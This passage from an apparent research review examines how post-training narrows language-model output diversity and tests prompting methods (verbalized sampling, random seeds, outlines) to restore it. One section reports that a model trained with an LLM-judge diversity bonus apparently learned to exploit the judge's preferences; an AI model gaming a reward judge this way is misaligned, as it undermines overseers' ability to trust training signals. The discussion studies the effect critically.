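Expected approaches = sum over i of [1 − C(M − nᵢ, 16) ÷ C(M, 16)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is generous to rare methods. If 60 of 64 solutions use one approach and four use another, the expected number is about 1.7, although the effective number is below 1.3.

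| Training | 3B: accuracy | 3B: approaches in 16 | 7B: accuracy | 7B: approaches in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.2% | 2.30 | 19.1% | 1.96 |
| Reward for correct answers | 28.4% | 1.71 | 37.1% | 1.76 |
| Plus bonus for varied embeddings | 25.8% | 1.69 | 31.9% | 1.51 |
| Plus bonus for varied wording | 28.8% | 1.61 | 38.4% | 1.52 |
| Plus bonus for varied equations | 29.3% | 1.75 | 39.4% | 1.57 |

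The figures for the trained 3B models are averages over three training runs, and those for the 7B models come from one run each. Accuracy is measured on OlympiadBench, and the approaches come from 150 problems easy enough for every 3B version to solve at least 16 times.

Every trained model used fewer approaches than its base model. For the 3B model, the bonuses made no clear difference, because the gaps between the trained versions are no larger than the variation between runs. Even the base models weren't very varied. A base model's 16 correct solutions to a problem covered about two approaches, although each problem had at least three that worked.

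The wording bonus did make the wording more varied. The average textual distance between solutions rose between steps 25 and 100 of training, and Lee and colleagues found that 80.6% of the rise came from greater distance between solutions with the same approach. The rest came from greater distance between solutions with different approaches and from a change in the mix of same-approach and different-approach pairs.

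That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on how many pairs share an approach. Suppose 80% of pairs do, which is plausible when 16 solutions cover about 1.5 approaches, and the difference in wording grows by the same amount for every pair. Same-approach pairs would then account for 80% of the rise, even though training had affected all pairs equally. The figure does rule out the hoped-for explanation that the model was getting its bonus mainly by finding new methods.

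With the equation bonus, sets of four solutions that all used one approach came to contain many more distinct equations, while sets that mixed two approaches hardly changed. The model apparently learned to write the same method with different algebra.

### Rewarding a judge's verdict

An alternative is to reward different methods directly. Lee and colleagues had a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters sort each batch of correct solutions by approach, and gave every solution a bonus of 1 ÷ √n, where n is the size of its group. Eight solutions with one approach earn 8 ÷ √8, or about 2.8, in total. If they split evenly between two approaches, they earn 4.0, so the model being trained should gain by using more approaches.

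Training with the bonus reduced the number of approaches the model used. GPT-5.2, which had no part in the training, counted an average of 1.43 approaches in 16 solutions, compared with 2.30 for the base model and 1.79 after ordinary training in the matching run. Two other versions of the bonus ended at about 1.5. The Qwen judge's count fell by 18% during training, while GPT-5.2's fell by 38%. Qwen found fewer approaches than GPT-5.2 before training and more afterwards.

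Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to exploit the judge's preferences. The growing disagreement between the judges supports this, but even the Qwen judge's variety score was lower at the end than at the start. If the model had fully learned to exploit the judge, that score would have risen. The bonus may therefore have been too weak to offset the narrowing, as well as easy to exploit. The experiment covers one 3B model, so it doesn't show whether a better judge or a larger bonus would work.

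All of these training results concern small base models and versions of them trained on mathematics, which received an ordinary request to reason step by step. None was a chat model that a user had asked for several methods. The results therefore explain how training can reward new phrasing by mistake, but not what a prompt can get from Gemini or GPT. (Whether post-training narrows creative writing in the same way is a separate question.)

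### Naming the method in the prompt

Lee and colleagues ran one experiment that used prompts to vary the solution method. They gave three small chat models a problem and told them to follow a specific plan, such as one of the approaches GPT-5.2 had proposed. They then compared sets of 16 solutions that followed one plan with sets of 16 spread over four plans, taking the most common answer in each set.

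With four plans, accuracy rose from 45.0% to 57.4% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 58.1% to 64.9% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 65.2% to 71.6% for GPT-4o-mini. This is probably because solutions that use the same method tend to repeat the same mistake, and repeated mistakes outvote the correct answer more often than mistakes from different methods do. When GPT-4o-mini proposed the plans itself, accuracy rose by only 2.4 points, from 67.4% to 69.8%, but the gain was still statistically significant.

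Nobody counted the methods in the finished solutions, so these gains are only indirect evidence that the models followed the plans. Still, rewording one method 16 times shouldn't produce such gains. The comparison also suggests that a small model can carry out more methods than it proposes, since it did better with a list it hadn't written.

In a last experiment, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a small model on replies that solved each problem by three different approaches, and another copy on replies that presented a single approach in numbered steps, in compact equations and with long explanations. On OlympiadBench, 67.6% of the first copy's solutions were correct, compared with 55.5% of the second's. The gap was smaller when counting problems with at least one correct solution out of three, which made up 69.8% for the first copy and 65.8% for the second. Most of the first copy's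 advantage therefore came from getting more of the three solutions right on problems that both copies could solve.

The first copy also used phrases such as "another approach" more often, although this counts phrases rather than methods. Its advantage was 11.7 points on problems where the original model could carry out the alternative approaches. On 30 problems where only a stronger model could carry them out, the advantage was 3.5 points, which is within the range of chance.

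## Prompts designed to produce variety: lists, stated probabilities, random seeds and outlines

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed getting more varied answers from a chat model by asking for several at once, with their probabilities. For example, the user writes "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities" instead of "Tell me a joke about coffee". They reported that this doubled the variety of jokes and restored much of the variety that models lose in post-training. Other researchers have put random words into the prompt or had the model plan its answers before writing them.

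### From one joke to five

In an online explainer, Zhang, Yu and colleagues show Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all answering a request for a coffee joke with the same one. Verbalized sampling works as follows:

1. The user asks for five responses, each with a number for its probability, and tells the model to sample at random from the full distribution of answers.
2. The model writes all five in one reply, so it can see the earlier jokes while writing the later ones.
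3. The user keeps all five, or picks one at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities.
4. To get more, the user repeats the request or asks for five more in the same conversation.

In one variation, the user asks only for unlikely answers, such as those with a probability below 0.10. The model writes these probabilities as text rather than calculating them from token probabilities, so a joke with a stated probability of 0.05 won't necessarily make up 5% of the replies to an ordinary request.

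### A taste for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues trace the repetition to the people who rate answers for post-training. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may prefer the more typical of two equally good jokes. In the researchers' model, leaving out a noise term, the score for an answer y is

r(y) = u(y) + α ln p(y)

where u(y) is the answer's real usefulness, p(y) is the probability the base model gives it (a stand-in for familiarity), and α is the strength of the raters' taste for the familiar.

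Reinforcement learning from human feedback pushes the model towards high scores, but with a penalty for moving away from the base model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of training gives each answer a probability proportional to

p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

When many answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α/β is 2. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, so the effective number of jokes falls from 2.8 to 1.9. All three jokes are still possible, but the least common one is now a quarter as likely as before.

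To test for this preference, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answer that a base model assigned a higher probability. An answer's chance of winning was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when its probability was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below. In four other datasets, raters preferred the more probable answer 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

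Ratings are correlated with familiarity, but it's less clear that a taste for familiarity is the reason. Raters may instead prefer the clearer of two equally correct answers, and clear text also tends to be more probable. GPT-4 gave the ratings in one of the four datasets, so the pattern isn't purely human. The estimates of α, 0.57 and 0.65, can't be used directly in the formula to predict how much a model's answers will narrow, because the researchers used the average log-probability per token and the formula requires the log-probability of the whole answer.

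The timing of the loss doesn't fit very well either. The researchers measured the variety of poems at each stage of training for Tulu 3, an open model family, on an embedding scale from 0 to 100. The base model scored 45.4. With ordinary prompting, the score fell to 20.8 after supervised training and 10.8 after preference training. About 70% of the drop therefore came before preference training began. The supervised examples may reflect a similar taste, but the formula doesn't cover them. Klypa and Cherednichenko's fine-tuned model also told the classic jokes without any preference training. However, Peeperkorn and colleagues found the largest drop at the preference stage in the two models they could check.

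### Jokes, poems and stories

The main experiments used 100 joke topics from Reddit's r/DadJokes forum, 100 opening lines of poems and 100 story openings, with nine or ten models per task. Each method produced 30 answers per prompt. Ordinary prompting used 30 separate replies, while lists and verbalized sampling used six replies with five answers each. Diversity was one minus the mean embedding similarity, as a percentage. The table averages the published scores over the models.

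| Task | Ordinary request | "Tell another" in one conversation | Plain list of five | Verbalized sampling | Verbalized ÷ ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 30.0 | 57.6 | 57.5 | 62.5 | 2.1 |
| Poems | 11.4 | 14.9 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 1.9 |
| Stories | 22.3 | 26.0 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 1.6 |

The last column shows the widely quoted gain of 1.6 to 2.1 times, which refers to embedding distance. Nobody counted the different jokes or plots, so the gain doesn't mean that users got twice as many ideas.

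For jokes, though, the printed examples show a clear change in content. Five ordinary requests for a joke about cars all produced the same joke about a fork in the road. Verbalized sampling produced five different ones, including one about a Jedi who drives a "Toy-Yoda". For drinking, the ordinary request gave five versions of the atoms joke, now set in a bar. Verbalized sampling gave five unrelated jokes, though one of them is the old line about losing three days on a whiskey diet. Some of the variety comes from failed jokes, such as one in which Snow White leaves her prince for "taking her for Grunted".

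The story examples show changes of plot too. With the opening "Without a goodbye", the ordinary request gave three stories in which Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, a friend moves to Patagonia, the last star goes out, and a DJ collapses in mid-song. Other stories from the same method star Kaelen, Commander Thorne and Aris, so a new plot can still come with one of the usual names. (All of these are examples the researchers selected, so they can't show how often the plot changes.)

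Human ratings come closer to measuring ideas. People followed instructions on what to compare and rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | What raters compared | Ordinary request | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | Set-up and punch line | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Stories | Plot | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Poems | Style | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |

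The raters saw almost no more plot variety in listed stories than in ordinary ones. Yet for DeepSeek-R1, the model that wrote these stories, listing had raised the embedding score from 24.8 to 41.8 in the main experiment. The prompts in the two tests differed, but much of the embedding gain from listing seems to have had little to do with plot. Verbalized sampling scored about 0.3 points higher with the raters. Each figure comes from 30 pairs, one model and ten topics, and a single person rated most of the pairs, so a difference of that size could be due to chance.

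Verbalized sampling reduced quality only slightly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judge, scored its jokes and poems about one point lower out of 100 and its stories three points lower. Weaker models lost more, and GPT-4.1-mini's stories fell from 50.1 to 43.4. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also report that larger models gain more variety. For poems, this was true of the two Gemini models they compared (14.8 points for Pro, 6.2 for Flash), but with the standard prompt GPT-4.1 gained less than GPT-4.1-mini (4.6 against 6.4).

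The claim that verbalized sampling recovers two-thirds of the base model's diversity comes from the Tulu poems. After preference training, verbalized sampling kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity score, and ordinary prompting kept 23.8%. These percentages are ratios of embedding distances for one task and one model family. They don't show that the chat model recovered two-thirds of the base model's ideas, because its varied poems may not resemble the base model's. Base models also follow requests unreliably, and off-topic poems raise the diversity score without adding good ideas.

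### Do the probabilities matter?

The table of embedding scores suggests that most of the gain comes from asking for a list. A plain list gave 85% of the gain for jokes, 66% for poems and 59% for stories. For jokes, asking for another one in the same conversation did as well as the list, so the gain seems to come from having the earlier jokes in the conversation.

A test that counted answers supports the same conclusion. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked eight models 40 questions such as "Name a US state" and collected 100 answers to each, with 20 per reply for lists and verbalized sampling. On average, the ordinary request covered 10% of the correct answers, the plain list 64% and verbalized sampling 67%. The plain list therefore achieved about 95% of verbalized sampling's gain over the ordinary request.

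The researchers do have a theoretical reason to expect more from stated probabilities than from a list alone. A model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt would list the same five jokes every time, and a user who picked one at random would have a 20% chance of getting each. If the model also states a probability for each joke, the user can pick in proportion to those probabilities, and the picks will match the base model's distribution if the stated probabilities do.

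The proof shows what stated probabilities could do if they were accurate. Five jokes can't cover everything a base model might tell, and the proof gives no reason to expect more variety, because picking jokes by unequal probabilities gives a less even spread than picking uniformly from the list. In the creative experiments, the researchers kept all the answers, so asking for probabilities could help only by changing what the model wrote.

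Stated probabilities may have increased variety, but other parts of the prompt could be responsible. The prompt also includes an instruction to sample at random from the full distribution, which might by itself discourage the usual answers. The researchers tried seven ways of describing the number, including a percentage, a "confidence" and perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is). No format was consistently best, which suggests that the number's exact meaning matters little.

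Asking for lower probabilities generally produced more variety. A model can't check whether a poem has a probability below 0.1%, so the instruction probably works as a request for something unusual. But on factual questions, GPT-4.1 covered fewer correct answers at a threshold of 0.01 than at 0.1. *Verbalized Sampling* says in the abstract of its 2026 conference version that the method "relieves the pressure to produce a single 'typical' answer", which would be equally true of a plain list.

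Stated probabilities are more clearly useful when the aim is to match a particular distribution. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for the 50 US states that were much closer to how often each state appears in web text than a list, which gives every state an equal share. But the models were only describing a distribution, not giving answers that followed it.

The same researchers also simulated people being asked to donate to charity and compared their donations with those in 200 real conversations. The gap, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.39 for ordinary prompting, 0.29 for lists, and 0.20 and 0.25 for two versions of verbalized sampling. The version with the smaller gap ignored the stated probabilities and picked a reply at random, but it also differed from the other version by letting the model decide how many replies to offer.

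The best evidence that verbalized sampling improves on a plain list comes from training data. Two models wrote 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each method, and the researchers fine-tuned three small models on them. Accuracy was higher with verbalized sampling in all six combinations, by 1.8 points on average. Comparing it with a list prompt that includes the same instruction to sample at random, but doesn't ask for probabilities, would show whether the probabilities cause the improvement.

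### Tests by other groups

In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked open models to list as many valid answers as possible, without stating probabilities. On 23 simple questions with a fixed set of correct answers, such as naming a country in North America, 50 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 96.9% of the set, so stated probabilities could add very little to a list on questions like these. They also found that asking for all the answers at once gave more variety than asking for one or two at a time, which supports the idea that a model benefits from seeing its earlier answers.

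For open-ended requests they used a different score, because a count of distinct answers rewards bad ones:

Coverage = (total quality of the distinct answers) ÷ (highest total possible for that number of answers)

On everyday requests from *NoveltyBench*, the best single model of 18 was an OLMo with one billion parameters. It gave 42.6 distinct answers out of 50, but their quality was poor, and its coverage was 23.8%. Picking the best model for each request would have given fewer distinct answers (38.8) but raised coverage to 33.0%. A program trained to guess the best model reached 26.3% coverage. Someone who already uses a list prompt may therefore gain by switching models between requests, if they can tell which model suits each one.

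Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026) independently tested verbalized sampling in *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*. They collected 20 answers to each of 100 prompts, and GPT-5.3-Chat rated how different the two answers in each pair were, from 1 to 10. A prompt's score is the average over its 190 pairs. On story prompts, GPT-5-mini scored 4.96 with ordinary requests and 4.69 with verbalized sampling.

That difference is too small to mean much. Scores varied widely between prompts, with standard deviations of 2.38 for ordinary requests and 1.66 for verbalized sampling. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 0.29 if we treat the two sets of scores as independent, which is slightly more than the difference. Stories were also one of the worse tasks for verbalized sampling, which scored a little higher than ordinary requests on poems, everyday questions and *NoveltyBench*, and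 lower on debate arguments. Averaged over all five tasks, the scores were 3.31 and 3.30.

Zhang, Xin and Zhong used the *NoveltyBench* classifier to count distinct answers among the 20. GPT-5-mini gave 15.3 distinct answers with ordinary requests and 9.8 with verbalized sampling. Two much larger models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3, showed similar drops, so GPT-5-mini's small size can't fully explain the decline.

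A list discourages repeats within one reply but not between replies, so several identical requests can return much the same list. Lists may also help newer models less. In the original joke experiment, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 49 and 56 with ordinary requests, while no other model scored above about 30. But neither point explains why variety should *fall* by a third. The classifier also makes mistakes, although it agreed with human labels on 88 of the 100 Infinity-Chat pairs that Liu and colleagues checked.

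### Random words and random strings

Someone who wants different answers from separate conversations can also make each prompt slightly different. Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, put unrelated words or a nonsense sentence (for example, "The sore enigma pauses eyestrain") before requests such as "Name 10 fruits high in vitamin C." They sent each of 100 requests to four models 100 times, with a new random word or sentence each time.

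With a random word in the prompt, the median number of different items rose from 18 to 35 for Gemma 3 4B, from 21 to 26 for Mistral Large, from 31 to 33 for Amazon's Nova Pro, and from 16 to 18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures are for requests without a qualifier such as "best-known". Using up to ten random words worked no better than using one.

Gemma's variety increased by much less than the apparent doubling, because most of the additional items were rare. If the reported entropies are in bits, as their size implies, Gemma's effective number of items rose only from about 14 to 18, and Claude's from 12.6 to 12.9. A value of 10 would mean the same ten items every time. Some new items may also be old ones spelled or described differently, because the count treats every different piece of text as a separate item. Agrawal and Goyal call the differences relatively small. Their results for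 random strings of letters match the random-word results in every figure, which is probably a mistake.

In a related method, String Seed of Thought, the model first writes a random string and then uses it as a seed for its answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes such strings as a source of randomness. When Zhang, Xin and Zhong tested the method on *NoveltyBench*, GPT-5-mini gave only 4.7 distinct answers out of 20, less than a third as many as with ordinary requests.

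Zhang, Xin and Zhong say that models largely ignore the string. They base this on a "transmission score", which is meant to measure how much of the variation in a seed or plan shows up in the answer:

T = I(Y; Z) ÷ H(Z)

Here H(Z) is the entropy of the seeds, and I(Y; Z) is the information that an answer Y carries about its seed Z. The estimate of I(Y; Z) compares how probable each answer was given its own seed with how probable it was given other seeds. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the score was at most 0.006 for random strings on the two main datasets, compared with about 0.5 for written plans.

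But a low score doesn't prove that the string had no effect. A string of 20 random letters contains about 94 bits of information, and choosing among 16 jokes takes only 4, so the score could be as low as 0.04 even if the string fully determined the joke. The small number of distinct answers is better evidence that the strings failed on *NoveltyBench*. They seem to have had some effect on poems, since the judge's score for Mistral rose from 1.92 to 4.17.

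An ordinary chat model hasn't been trained to turn a meaningless string into an idea, so it isn't surprising that such strings work poorly. *Forty Shades of Blue* proposes training a model to give different kinds of answers for special mode tokens. *PRISM* (2026) also aims to make a model's variety controllable, and reports that this preserves more variety during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Such seeds could carry meaning without being described in words, but users can't add them to an existing model by prompting.

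### Planning different answers first

Zhang, Xin and Zhong propose varying the plan. In one version, the model writes 20 short outlines in a single reply, each with four to six keywords for tone, format, perspective and focus. Under the prompt's rules, no two outlines may share more than one keyword. The model then writes one answer from each outline. In another version, the model suggests four dimensions with eight possible values each, and a program picks combinations that differ as much as possible.

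The table arranges the methods by where they introduce variation. The judge's scores are for GPT-5-mini's stories, with standard deviations across prompts in brackets. The other columns give the number of distinct answers out of 20 on *NoveltyBench*.

| Method | What varies | Judge's score | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | Random choice of words | 4.96 (2.38) | 15.3 | 17.9 | 14.5 | 11.0 |
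| Verbalized sampling | Choice of words, with earlier answers in view | 4.69 (1.66) | 9.8 | 11.6 | 9.7 | 11.0 |
| Random string | Meaningless seed | 3.55 (1.36) | 4.7 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| Combined keywords | Plan | 6.16 (1.31) | 16.5 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 13.2 |
| Written outlines | Plan | 8.71 (1.07) | 16.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 | 13.9 |

Outlines are far ahead on the judge's score, and the gap is much too large to be chance. The judge also rated the stories' quality about the same as before. The plans clearly change the text. Answers from different outlines were further apart in embedding distance than answers from the same outline, and when the researchers forced the keyword plans to share more values, the answers became proportionally more alike.

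It is less clear how much outlines change the ideas. On *NoveltyBench*, outlines raised GPT-5-mini's score from the judge from 2.9 to about 7, but the number of distinct answers rose only from 15.3 to 16.8. For DeepSeek, the number of distinct answers hardly changed with outlines, and raising the temperature to 1.5 produced more (19.3). These gains were small partly because ordinary requests already came close to the maximum of 20. Qwen had more room to improve and gained more.

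The plans may be another reason. The prompt's examples of good keywords are "instructional tone", "bullet-point format", "second-person" and "focus on failure cases". The first three change only how an answer presents its content. If the same advice appears once as a list and once as a letter, a judge may well call the two very different, even though the user has received only one piece of advice. An outline that specified the plot of a story or the punch line of a joke would vary ideas better, much as Lee and colleagues varied solutions by giving the model a mathematical method to follow.

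Zhang, Xin and Zhong classify verbalized sampling as a method with no separate source of variation, because every request uses the same prompt. But their outlines also come from a list, so the model sees its earlier outlines while writing the next one. It is also explicitly told to make them different, an instruction the standard verbalized-sampling prompt lacks. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the planning or the instruction helps. Asking for 20 complete answers in one list, with the same instruction, would separate the two effects.

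## Are the missing ideas lost or only rare? Poems, random choices and base models

When asked for five jokes, a chat model can tell some that it rarely tells when asked for only one, so it must have kept those jokes. But it may not have kept every idea its base model had, since post-training could have suppressed some ideas and removed others.

### Four tests for a missing idea

Suppose nobody has ever seen a certain chat model compare time to a landlord. Researchers could look for the missing metaphor in four ways:

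1. Sampling: send the ordinary request thousands of times.
2. Prompting: change the request without mentioning landlords, for example by asking for twenty unusual metaphors.
3. Base-model comparison: collect metaphors from the chat model and from its own base model, and compare only those of similar quality.
4. Retraining: fine-tune the chat model lightly and send the ordinary request again.

| Test | If the model passes | If it fails |
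|---|---|---|
| Sampling | It can produce the landlord metaphor. | The metaphor's rate is probably below a limit set by the number of samples. |
| Prompting | The capability was only suppressed. | The capability is lost, or the prompt was the wrong one. |
| Base-model comparison | It is as varied as its base model, so post-training didn't narrow it. | Post-training narrowed its output, by loss or by suppression. |
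| Retraining | The training either uncovered the metaphor or taught it. | This is some evidence of loss, but weak if the training was very light. |

A test of whether an idea is lost or only rare shouldn't supply the idea in the prompt. Almost any chat model can write about time as a landlord if the user suggests it, but that shows that the model can carry out the idea, not that it can come up with it. These abilities can differ. For example, Lee and colleagues' small model solved more problems when given a list of methods it hadn't written.

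If sampling or prompting clearly recovers the missing ideas, the model hasn't lost them. Failed attempts can't prove that the ideas are lost, however many there are, because someone might still find a prompt that recovers them.

### What a sample can miss

If an idea has probability p in each reply, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent replies is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An idea with a probability of 0.001 has about a 5% chance of appearing at least once in 50 replies, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. Its absence from a small sample is therefore very weak evidence that it has been lost. As a rule of thumb, an idea absent from n replies has a rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A metaphor missing from one model's 50 replies in Jiang and colleagues' study could still have a rate of nearly 6%. For a joke missing from the thousand requests of 2023, the limit is 0.3%.

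Ideas that are individually rare can also be common as a group. A model with 200 rare metaphors, each with a probability of 0.001, would use one of them in a fifth of its replies. A batch of 50 replies would contain about ten of them, but any particular one would nearly always be missing.

The formula is misleading if the sampling settings remove unlikely words. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used a temperature of 0.6 and kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. Suppose the favourite next word has a probability of 90% and ten alternatives have 1% each. The low temperature raises the favourite to over 99%, and the cutoff then discards all ten alternatives, so none of them could appear at that point in the text, however many replies were sampled.

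Very large samples have the opposite problem. Without a cutoff, a language model gives every possible text some probability, so an unlimited sample would eventually contain any metaphor by chance, along with much gibberish. A pass is informative only if the idea appears at a useful rate and in replies that make sense.

### Thousands of rhymes, used unevenly

For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected about 1.13 million poems from 16 open models. To keep the results from depending on one wording, they had 19 models each write one request for every combination of 15 poetic forms and 248 topics. Each of the 16 models answered all 70,680 requests once.

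Counting only rhymes at most two lines apart, the number of different words each model rhymed ranged from 3,794 for the smallest Qwen model to 6,929 for the larger OLMo model. These words formed between 9,817 and 20,077 different pairs per model, but the most frequent 1% of pairs, about 100 to 200, made up between 31% and 50% of all uses. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models can write varied poems but avoid doing so, and call this laziness.

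They are probably right that the rare rhymes are available. A batch of 50 poems would have contained almost none of them. But the sample is less like the sampling test than its size suggests, because every request was different and each model received it only once. A poem about prison needs words that a poem about the sea doesn't, so some of the variety came from the topics. We don't know how many rhymes a model would use in 70,000 poems on one topic.

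Some of the rare material is also accidental or wrong. The program counted any two nearby line endings that rhymed, even in unrhymed forms, so the totals include chance rhymes. The words unique to one model family include Qwen's "unrelentless", which appears in 20 poems, and pieces of words that GPT-OSS split with hyphens. Nobody rated the poems, so it is unclear how many of the unusual rhymes were good.

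More importantly, counting rhymes and words doesn't measure the variety of ideas in the poems. For a haiku about incarceration, OLMo began with "Cold stone walls confine" and Llama with "Cold steel walls confine". "Stone" and "steel" count as different words, but most readers would say the two lines are essentially the same. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models began 17% of theirs with "In twilight's hush". These figures don't show how many different ideas about light or twilight the poems contained.

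The comparison with people is rough. In 1,442 published poems, the top 1% of rhyme pairs made up only 12% of uses. Matthews and Hamilton acknowledge that these poems don't match the models' in form or topic and come from unusually good writers. The size of the collection also matters, because common pairs have less chance to repeat in a small one. If each pair's frequency were inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words, the top 1% would cover 39% of uses among 1,000 different pairs and 56% among 20,000. Drawing 1,442 poems from each model, matched to the human ones by form and topic, would give a fairer comparison.

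The study had no base models either. It can't show whether the models used rhymes more evenly before post-training.

### Random numbers and hiding places

Unlike creative requests, a request for a random number has a correct distribution of answers. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. They used the Llama 3.1 base model in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and four chat versions of each.

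A fair draw would pick each of the 11 numbers about 9% of the time. The base models came fairly close. The chat versions all favoured 7, which is also a common choice among people, and Meta's own chat version picked it most of the time. By a standard measure, the chat versions were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models. But 7 was also the base models' most common answer, so the preference seems to begin before post-training and grow stronger during it.

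Raising the temperature didn't fix this. West and Potts raised it for each of the smaller chat models until its next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's. The chat models' numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base models', apparently because much of the extra probability went to tokens that weren't valid numbers.

Asking for ten numbers at once made the totals much more even. Three of the four large chat models came closer to an even spread than the large base model did. They did this largely by avoiding repeats. A fair sequence of ten such numbers contains about three repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. For every chat model, the most common number of repeats was zero. The list prompt brought out the neglected numbers, but the models' choices weren't independent, so the lists would still be a poor source of numbers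 for someone who needed real randomness.

These models can still produce the number 4, since the prompt supplies the whole range and every number is easy to write. Post-training weakened their ability to choose evenly, which is different from losing an idea. A similar weakness might explain why a model that can produce many metaphors keeps choosing the river, but the experiment can't show that the model has this range.

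Base models choose more randomly than chat models, though not perfectly, and this helps them in games. West and Potts had the models play a version of hide-and-seek against a program that could see their probabilities and always searched the most likely place. A perfectly random player would win about 86% of rounds, for a net score (wins minus losses) of 71 points. The large base model scored 51. The best large chat version, which had only supervised training, scored 6, and Meta's chat version scored −38. In rock-paper-scissors, where perfect play would score zero, the large base model lost by 15 points and the chat versions lost by 21 to 50.

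### Four-line poems in a contest

West and Potts also asked the 70-billion-parameter models for four-line poems and held contests among poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. Each contest had five poems from the base model and five from each of two chat models. Online workers compared the poems in pairs, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate contests.

The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests. If the fifteen poems in each contest had been equally good, this would have happened about once in 81 tries. But the test was small, with only about eight comparisons per poem in each contest. The published result also concerns winners, so it depends heavily on one good poem per topic. The base model never won for pleasantness. It won one contest for overall preference, but the median rank of its poems there was 10.5 out of 15, the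 worst of the three models.

The printed poems are the best evidence that the extra variety isn't all noise. One base-model poem calls sleep "a temporary death", another is a plea to become gentle and kind, and a third is a bedtime rhyme about tiptoeing feet. On coffee, one describes brain chemistry and another an unrequited love. The grammar occasionally fails ("kind and unhard"), but these are different ideas and a reader can follow them. By contrast, all five of one chat model's sleep poems begin with "Softly", and its five coffee poems all lift a fog. (The paper is inconsistent about which chat model wrote one of the coffee poems.)

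West and Potts generated texts until they had enough with four lines and kept only those, so a user who asked the base model once might have received something very different. Nobody checked whether the base model had copied its more striking lines from existing poems. Raters would probably have mistaken copied lines for original ones.

### Better stories, fewer kinds

Karouzos and colleagues made a larger comparison with OLMo 3, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. They collected 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the two final chat versions kept only 34% and 38% of the base model's embedding distance. The stage with the largest drop depended on the training examples. For Think, a version that reasons before answering, supervised training on text from two other models caused nearly all of the loss. For Instruct, which answers directly, the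 supervised and preference stages both contributed.

The table gives their results for stories. Word variety runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a set of texts repeats the same phrases. The last row covers six versions that had reinforcement learning but neither supervised nor preference training.

| OLMo 3 version | Average embedding distance | Word variety | Wins against the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
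| Base model | 0.54 | 0.23 | |
| Instruct | 0.20 | 0.79 | over 97% |
| Think | 0.20 | 0.80 | over 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.52–0.55 | 0.29–0.40 | about 50% |

Karouzos and colleagues read the first two columns as evidence that chat models express the same content in more varied words. That may be true, but the base model's low word variety could also come from stories that get stuck and repeat their sentences. The temperature of 0.6 was well below the 1.0 recommended for this base model, and low temperatures make such loops more likely. The stories may therefore differ in meaning partly because many are broken in different places.

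The win rates support the same conclusion. A language model acting as judge preferred the chat versions' stories almost every time, so the stories being compared were far from equal in quality. (The judge might also penalize originality, as West and Potts's human raters seem to have done, but that could hardly explain a 97% win rate.) The versions trained with only reinforcement learning kept nearly all of the variety, and the judge rated their stories about as good as the base model's, which were not very good.

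The comparison is fairer when a program can check the answers. On six such tasks, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only, which excludes variety that came from mistakes. For requests with strict format rules, 83% of the drop in diversity remained. The figure was 57–64% in mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two sets of programming problems. So post-training narrowed the range of correct answers on most tasks, but some of the base model's apparent variety came from wrong answers.

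These measurements still use embedding distances, which are a poor guide to solution methods. On school word problems, the base model's correct answers already had an effective number of only 1.7 by this kind of measure, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the chat versions, so there was little variety to lose. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that hardly any of these problems have three workable approaches.

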